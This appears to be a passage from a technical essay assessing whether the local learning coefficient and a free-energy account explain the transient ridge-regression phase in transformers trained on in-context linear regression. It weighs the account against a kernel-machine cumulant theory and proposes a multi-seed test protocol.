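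The three studies that report a rise in the LLC when the network switches solutions are less independent than their varied tasks suggest, because Daniel Murfet is an author of all three and they all use samplers of the same family. In the autoencoder and the gridworld, the later solution also handles more cases than the earlier one. The network gives up a general ability for a more complex specialized one only in the regression, urn, classification and Markov chain tasks, and of these only the regression task has LLC estimates.

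## Results that would count against the account

The LLC evidence for transient ridge comes mainly from one study with one training seed. The free energy account makes four predictions that further evidence could contradict.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Within a run, the LLC is lower at the transient solution than at its successor | No lasting rise relative to the unlimited-task run | Holds at some smaller $M$, unclear at larger $M$ |
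| Networks skip ridge when the memorizing solution is also the simpler one | A full approach to ridge at such an $M$ | Roughly holds, but a rival explanation also predicts it |
| The loss and LLC gaps reproduce the turning points | Wrong order or wrong spacing | Order holds, spacing fails on the published estimates |
| Every finite $M$ eventually switches to memorizing | A network that could memorize but stays near ridge | Fails in runs of 150,000 steps |

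A rise in the estimate would count against the first prediction only if it lasted and was larger than the sampler alone could produce, for example through chains that drift from the ridge solution toward the memorizing one. A spike is not enough, because the estimate can also spike while performance on the data stays the same, as it did in the gridworld.

Whether the LLC rises or falls also has to be measured, since memorizing is not always more complex. Lakkapragada mentions a small test on fitting sine waves in which a wide network, meant to memorize, had a lower LLC estimate than a compact model built from Fourier components. The two models had different architectures, so the test is weak evidence about changes within one network, but it is a reason not to assume the direction.

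### Whether the loss gap can explain the turning points

Carroll and colleagues estimate that the LLC of the memorizing solution levels off above $M = 32$. If it does, only the shrinking loss gap can explain why models trained on larger task sets switch later. They plot the losses but don't tabulate them, though we can estimate the gap from the formulas for the two predictors.

After $j$ examples, the average squared error of ridge regression is

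$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}.$$

This falls from 8 with no examples to about 0.14 with 15, and averages about 2.5 over the 16 positions. The memorizing predictor makes large errors only while several stored tasks remain plausible. The expected number of wrong tasks that fit the context about as well as the right one is roughly

$$\nu_j = (M-1)\,\sigma^j\,\mathbb{E}\left[\det(XX^\top)^{-1/2}\right].$$

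With 32 tasks, the expected number of plausible wrong tasks, $\nu_j$, is 4.3 after one example, 0.65 after two and 0.11 after three. If the number of plausible wrong tasks follows a Poisson distribution and all plausible tasks get equal weight, the memorizing predictor's error is ridge regression's error times $1 - (1-e^{-\nu_j})/\nu_j$. Averaging over positions gives the loss gaps below. The predicted delays assume a constant LLC gap, a crossover near 1,000 samples, and a sample size $n$ proportional to training steps.

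| $M$ | Estimated loss gap | Turning point (step) | Predicted delay from the row above | Observed delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.57 | 3,180 | | |
| 46 | 1.50 | 3,300 | 1.06 times | 1.04 times |
| 64 | 1.43 | 9,200 | 1.06 times | 2.79 times |
| 128 | 1.29 | 14,700 | 1.13 times | 1.60 times |
| 256 | 1.15 | 29,700 | 1.14 times | 2.02 times |

When the number of tasks rises from 32 to 256, the shrinking loss gap accounts for a delay in the turning point by a factor of about 1.4, but the observed factor was 9.3. Measuring training by the summed learning rate makes the mismatch worse, because the rate was rising linearly and each observed delay factor therefore has to be squared.

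The loss gaps are approximate, but more accurate values would not eliminate a difference this large. Between 46 and 64 tasks, for example, the loss gap can shrink by a factor of at most about 1.85, because the memorizing predictor must make an error of nearly 8 at the first position and never does worse than ridge regression on average. That allows a delay by a factor of about two, which is less than the observed 2.79.

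The turning points come later with each increase in the number of tasks from 16 to 256, as the account predicts. This is weak support, because any explanation in which more tasks are harder to memorize would predict the same order. The spacing of the turning points is more informative. To reproduce it, the LLC gap would have to grow by a factor of about 2.3 between 46 and 64 tasks, and by a factor of about 3 between 32 and 128.

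Growth like that could be hard to see in a plot. If the LLC of ridge were 100 and that of the memorizing solution rose from 104 to 112, the gap would triple while the curve looked nearly flat. However, gaps that small may not produce a ridge phase. If lower-order terms are ignored, the formula gives one only when the LLC gap exceeds 2.7 times the loss gap. At $M = 32$, the LLC gap must therefore exceed 17 if the squared error is converted to a log-likelihood with the factor of 4 derived earlier, or about 270 with the factor of 64 for whole sequences.

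The published estimates therefore count against the third prediction, at least in its quantitative form. The account could still hold if longer chains showed that the LLC of the memorizing solution keeps growing, which is possible because the chains were short. Numerical estimates with error bars for each $M$ would be a good start.

### What would excuse the task diversity threshold

The fourth prediction fails as it stands. Between 256 and 362 tasks, the estimated loss gap falls only from 1.15 to 1.09, so if the LLC gap were constant, the switch would come about 7% later. But the run with 362 tasks stayed near ridge until step 150,000. For the switch to come after that step, the LLC gap would have to grow almost fourfold while the number of tasks grows by only 41%.

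Carroll and colleagues list several possible causes, such as limited capacity, and each one would save the prediction only if someone confirmed it independently. The following measurements would do this:

- **Capacity.** Train the same architecture to copy the outputs of dMMSE for 362 or more tasks, then continue with the ordinary loss. If the network reaches a loss well below that of ridge and stays there, it can represent the memorizing solution, and capacity is not the cause.
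- **Training time.** Extend the runs tenfold. In the urn task, very long runs by Wurgaft and colleagues did switch eventually, which makes this worth trying, but it does not show that the regression networks would.
- **Loss of the ability to change.** Take a network that has stayed near ridge for 150,000 steps and train it on only 64 tasks. If it memorizes them as quickly as a network taken from an early checkpoint, it has not lost the ability to do so.

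The remaining suggestion is that gradient training departs from Bayesian inference above the threshold. This might be true, but the account would still fail, because the free energy formula would not predict when networks switch.

The copying experiment would also provide a way to estimate the LLC of the memorizing solution above the threshold. Carroll and colleagues say they have no obvious way to do this, because none of their runs reach that solution there. However, a network trained to copy dMMSE might store the tasks differently from one that reached the solution through ordinary training.

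### Transience in a model with fixed features

The most developed rival comes from Turnbull and Simon, who derive the rise and fall of the general solution without any change in the LLC. They study kernel machines, which combine features fixed before training:

$$f(z) = \sum_i w_i\,h_i(z).$$

Here $z$ is the context with its new input, the $h_i$ are the fixed features, and training changes only the weights $w_i$. In the theory, each combination of features has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly it varies over the training data, and such a learner fits combinations with large eigenvalues much sooner than those with small ones.

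For in-context regression, these combinations are approximately polynomials in the inputs and targets, and lower degrees have larger eigenvalues. The learner therefore goes through three phases:

1. At degree one, it predicts with the average of the training tasks.
2. At degree three, it uses the sum of the products $y_i x_i$, the rough version of ridge regression given earlier.
3. From degree five, it uses products of several targets, which pull its estimate toward individual training tasks.

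The link between ridge regression and memorizing comes from cumulants, a series of statistics that describe a distribution. The first three are the mean, the covariance and a measure of asymmetry, and the fourth is the measure of heavy tails mentioned earlier. All cumulants after the second are zero for a normal distribution, but not for a finite set of tasks drawn from one.

Replacing the $M$ tasks in the formula for dMMSE with a normal distribution of the same mean and covariance gives exactly ridge regression with that mean and covariance as its prior. Apart from sampling error in the mean and covariance, dMMSE and ridge regression therefore differ through the higher cumulants of the task set. Turnbull and Simon prove that each cumulant of order $k$ first appears in full at polynomial degree $2k-1$, which is degree five for the third cumulant and degree seven for the fourth. A learner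 that has only reached degree three has therefore not used either in full.

They confirmed this with a random features network, a two-layer network whose first layer stays frozen. It had 8,192 features and trained on eight tasks of four numbers each, with five examples per context. Its error on new tasks fell as it learned the degree-three term, after roughly 100,000 to a million sequences, and rose again beyond about 10 million, as it learned higher-degree terms. This happened even though the network could not build new internal mechanisms.

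The theory's method for finding the polynomials is an approximation that has been checked numerically but not proved in general. Transformers also match ridge regression more closely than the degree-three polynomial does. Still, the example shows that transience does not require two competing solutions.

### Why the LLC is constant there

Take any minimum $w^*$ of the expected squared error of such a model. Because the output is linear in the weights, the loss is exactly

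$$\ell(w) = \ell(w^*) + (w-w^*)^\top G\,(w-w^*), \qquad G_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[h_i(z)\,h_j(z)\right].$$

The matrix $G$ depends on the features and the data but not on $w^*$. If $G$ has rank $r$, the loss is quadratic in $r$ directions and flat in the rest, so the LLC is $r/2$ at every minimum. The minima also form a single flat set. Ridge regression is not among them when $M$ is finite, so it has no LLC of its own, and the loss falls continuously as training passes it.

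Two parameters are enough to show this. Let $a$ stand for the regression term and $b$ for the memorizing term, and let the training loss be

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.01\,(b-1)^2.$$

New tasks need $a = 1$ but $b = 0$, so let the new-task error be $(a-1)^2 + b^2$. Starting from zero and following the gradient continuously gives:

| Time | $a$ | $b$ | Training loss | New-task error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
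| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.505 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.000 | 0.99 |

The new-task error falls almost to zero and then returns nearly to where it began, while the training loss falls throughout. There is one minimum, and its LLC is 1.

The usual LLC estimate would nevertheless rise during this run. With $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and chains long enough to converge, it is 0.84 at time 4 and 0.98 at time 500. It is lower at time 4 because the chain that starts there can still lower the loss by increasing $b$. An estimator based on the variance of the sampled loss returns 0.97 at both times. So a rise in the usual estimate alone does not distinguish a move between two basins from slow progress within one, but a second estimator might.

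### The Bayesian reply

Defenders of the free energy account can reply that complexity grows in kernel machines too, if we measure it at a finite sample size. The theory that Turnbull and Simon use contains such a measure. For eigenvalues $\mu_i$, $n$ samples and a penalty $\delta$ on large weights, it defines a threshold $\zeta$ by

$$\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \zeta} + \frac{\delta}{\zeta} = n.$$

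The sum counts the combinations that the learner has effectively fitted. As $n$ grows, $\zeta$ falls, more eigenvalues exceed it, and the count increases. The sum has the same form as the LLC estimate in a quadratic bowl, up to a factor of one half.

The two-parameter example also shows transience when the learner is Bayesian, and this learner does trade fit against complexity. With a standard normal prior on $a$ and $b$, and the loss above as the average negative log-likelihood, the posterior mean after $n = 10$ samples is $a = 0.91$ and $b = 0.09$, fairly close to the general solution. After 1,000 samples, $b$ is 0.91, and the effective number of fitted directions, counting one half for each, has risen from 0.50 to 0.95.

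I think this reply works for the broad idea of a trade-off but not for the specific explanation based on the LLC. In the example, the prior keeps $b$ small at first, and the terms $\lambda \log n$ cannot favour the general solution because there is only one minimum. A linear model's effective complexity grows with $n$ but does not depend on the position in parameter space, so at fixed sampler settings, an estimate free of slope effects should be the same before and after the switch. A clear rise in such an estimate for a transformer would show that it does something a linear model cannot. The rise would not refute the claim that transformers learn cumulants in order, since a network could do that while its curvature changes.

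### Where transience begins

The second prediction is less distinctive than it seems, because Turnbull and Simon's theory also implies that networks with very few tasks should skip ridge. After subtracting their mean, $M$ tasks span at most $M-1$ directions. A learner that knows only the mean and covariance of the tasks cannot adapt to a new task in the remaining directions. For $M \le D$, its average squared error on new tasks is at least

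$$(D-M+1)\left(1+\frac1M\right).$$

With $D = 8$, this is 6.25 for four tasks, 3.5 for six and 1.1 for eight, compared with 8 for always predicting zero. The bound disappears from nine tasks on. The main study fits this pattern. It found a partial dip at six and eight tasks, and a full approach to ridge regression only from 16 tasks on. A random features network with the same $D$ also followed the memorizing predictor on new tasks up to four tasks, then moved toward ridge regression. This network's LLC is the same for every solution, so a crossing of two LLCs cannot explain where the change occurred.

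Training on a few evenly spread tasks could distinguish the two explanations. For example, nine tasks at the corners of a regular simplex span all eight directions equally. If their memorizing solution is simpler than ridge, as it seems to be for slightly smaller task sets, the free energy account predicts that training goes straight to the memorizing solution. Turnbull and Simon's theory predicts a ridge phase first. They tested a smaller version with four tasks in three dimensions and contexts of 96 examples. Their random features network came close to the general solution and had not begun to memorize after more than 800 million sequences. No one has published a transformer result for this case.

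### Changing the tasks without changing their number

Turnbull and Simon's transformer experiment tests the cumulant explanation more directly. It used three sets of 256 tasks, with a mean of exactly zero and identity covariance. Each network trained for 300,000 steps of 64 sequences at a constant learning rate.

| Task set | Size of the fourth cumulant | Behaviour on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sample | 5.2 to 5.7 | Approaches ridge, then begins to memorize |
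| Symmetric, fourth cumulant reduced | 2.39 | Approaches ridge, memorizes later |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant removed | at most 0.002 | Approaches ridge and stays there |

A symmetric set here consists of 128 vectors and their negatives, so all its odd cumulants are zero. The ordinary sample also differs from the other two in its third cumulant, so part of its earlier switch could come from asymmetry. Comparing the two symmetric sets avoids this problem.

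The free energy account can accommodate this result only if the LLCs differ in a particular way. As noted earlier, the loss gap should be similar for all three sets. *Patterning* (2026) uses the principle that, among solutions of equal loss, the LLC determines which one the posterior favours. Here the losses are about equal across the task sets, so to leading order the differences in timing must come from the LLC. If $n_1$ is the crossover for one set and $n_2$ for another, then

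$$\frac{\Delta\lambda_2}{\Delta\lambda_1} = \frac{n_2/\log n_2}{n_1/\log n_1}.$$

The ridge solution depends only on the mean and covariance, so its LLC should be nearly the same for every set. The memorizing solution would therefore have to be simplest for the ordinary sample, more complex for the set with a reduced fourth cumulant, and most complex for the set with no fourth cumulant. If the run on the ordinary sample switched a tenth of the way through training and the run on the set with no fourth cumulant had not switched by the end, the LLC gap between the two solutions would have to be at least roughly eight times as large for that set as for the ordinary sample.

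A simple count of stored numbers suggests the opposite order. A network could memorize a symmetric set with about half the storage, because 128 of its vectors are the negatives of the other 128. Measurements showing the order that the account requires would be strong evidence for the account, because neither the number of tasks nor the storage count suggests that order.

### Explanations based on speed and cooperation

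In kinetic explanations, such as the model by Nguyen and Reddy that Carroll and colleagues summarize, the general method appears first because networks acquire it faster. This implies nothing about whether the LLC rises at the switch.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found in *Strategy Coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning* that, in classification, the early and late strategies share the network's second layer but differ in the first, and that the later strategy helps the earlier one form. These findings don't predict whether the LLC will rise or fall, but they suggest that any change should come mostly from the first layer, where a layer-by-layer estimate could detect it.

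### Choices that could rescue the account

Several parts of the account remain open, and together they could make it compatible with almost any result.

The most flexible part of the account is the relation between training steps and $n$. Any increasing function would preserve the order of the turning points, and one can always be chosen to pass through all of them. With a constant LLC gap, $n$ would have to grow by about 6% between steps 3,180 and 3,300, and then by only another 6% up to step 9,200. This is possible in principle, but it would describe the data without explaining it.

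Theory does not yet determine this relation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls it a central open question whether the geometry behind the LLC predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects, and Elliott and colleagues describe the link to ordinary training as conjectural. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses a more tractable case, noisy gradient training with small steps along the set of parameters that fit a fixed sample perfectly. It leaves open whether a similar theory could describe movement among near-minimizers. The ridge and memorizing solutions have quite different losses, so the result does not apply to them.

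Lower-order terms could also explain a result that seems to contradict the account. Suppose the crossover for 46 tasks comes at 1,000 samples, with the loss in units of squared error. Moving the crossover for 64 tasks to 2,790 samples with the same LLC gap would require adding about 2,300 to the log-odds for ridge at 64 tasks, and nothing at 46. Doubling the curvature of the memorizing basin in about 6,500 directions would add that much. In a network with 2.65 million parameters, nobody can rule that out without measuring it.

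The third choice is which parameters count as the solution. Carroll and colleagues consider both the final parameters and some unknown intermediate ones. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) goes further and treats the neighbourhood of any parameter along the training path as a model in its own right. This helps in studying a network at a particular time, but it is too permissive for a test, because if the final parameters gave the wrong order of LLCs, one could point to an earlier checkpoint, and if that failed, to another.

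### A protocol for a decisive test

Researchers would have to fix all of these choices before seeing the main results. A reasonable version could go as follows.

1. **Use a pilot run to set the rules.** Choose the sampler settings, the smoothing and the scale of the loss on one training run, publish them, and exclude that run from the results. Define the transient checkpoint as the one with the lowest new-task loss. Define its successor as the first later checkpoint whose predictions have covered 90% of the distance from ridge regression to dMMSE.
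2. **Train several seeds.** Use 4, 8, 16, 32, 46, 64, 90, 128, 256 and 362 tasks, plus an unlimited-task control, with five seeds each. Every seed should have its own starting parameters and its own task set. At the three to four TPU hours per run that Carroll and colleagues report, the 55 runs would take about 165 to 220 hours.
3. **Build reference solutions.** For each finite $M$, train networks to copy dMMSE and ridge regression, then let them settle under the ordinary loss. Record whether they stay where they are, because a ridge network that drifts away was not at a minimum.
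4. **Apply two estimators.** Compute the usual estimate and the noise-corrected variance estimate from the same kind of chains, at two different distances from the checkpoint. Estimate the control's LLC on sequences from the same $M$ tasks.
5. **Include a model with a known answer.** Apply both estimators to a random features network as it passes through ridge. Its true LLC is constant, so any rise shows how much the procedure can produce by itself.
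6. **Predict turning points that were not used for fitting.** Fit $n$ as a power of the training step with the runs for 16, 32, 64 and 128 tasks, setting the lower-order terms to zero or estimating them separately. Then predict the turning points for 46, 90 and 256 tasks from the measured loss and LLC gaps.

The following results would count as failures:

- At two or more values of $M$ between 16 and 128, the LLC rises relative to the control in at most two of the five seeds, with either estimator. Support would require a rise in all five, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. Three or four would be inconclusive.
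- Networks come close to ridge in all five seeds at an $M$ where the memorizing solution has both the lower loss and the lower LLC.
- The predicted turning points are off by more than a factor of 1.5, or are no more accurate than a power law in $M$ fitted to the same four task sets.
- At 362 tasks, the network that copied dMMSE keeps its lower loss under ordinary training, yet runs of 1.5 million steps from the usual starting point never leave ridge. Each of these long runs would take 30 to 40 TPU hours.
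- Among task sets of equal size, the one with the fourth cumulant removed switches last or not at all, but its memorizing solution does not have the highest LLC.
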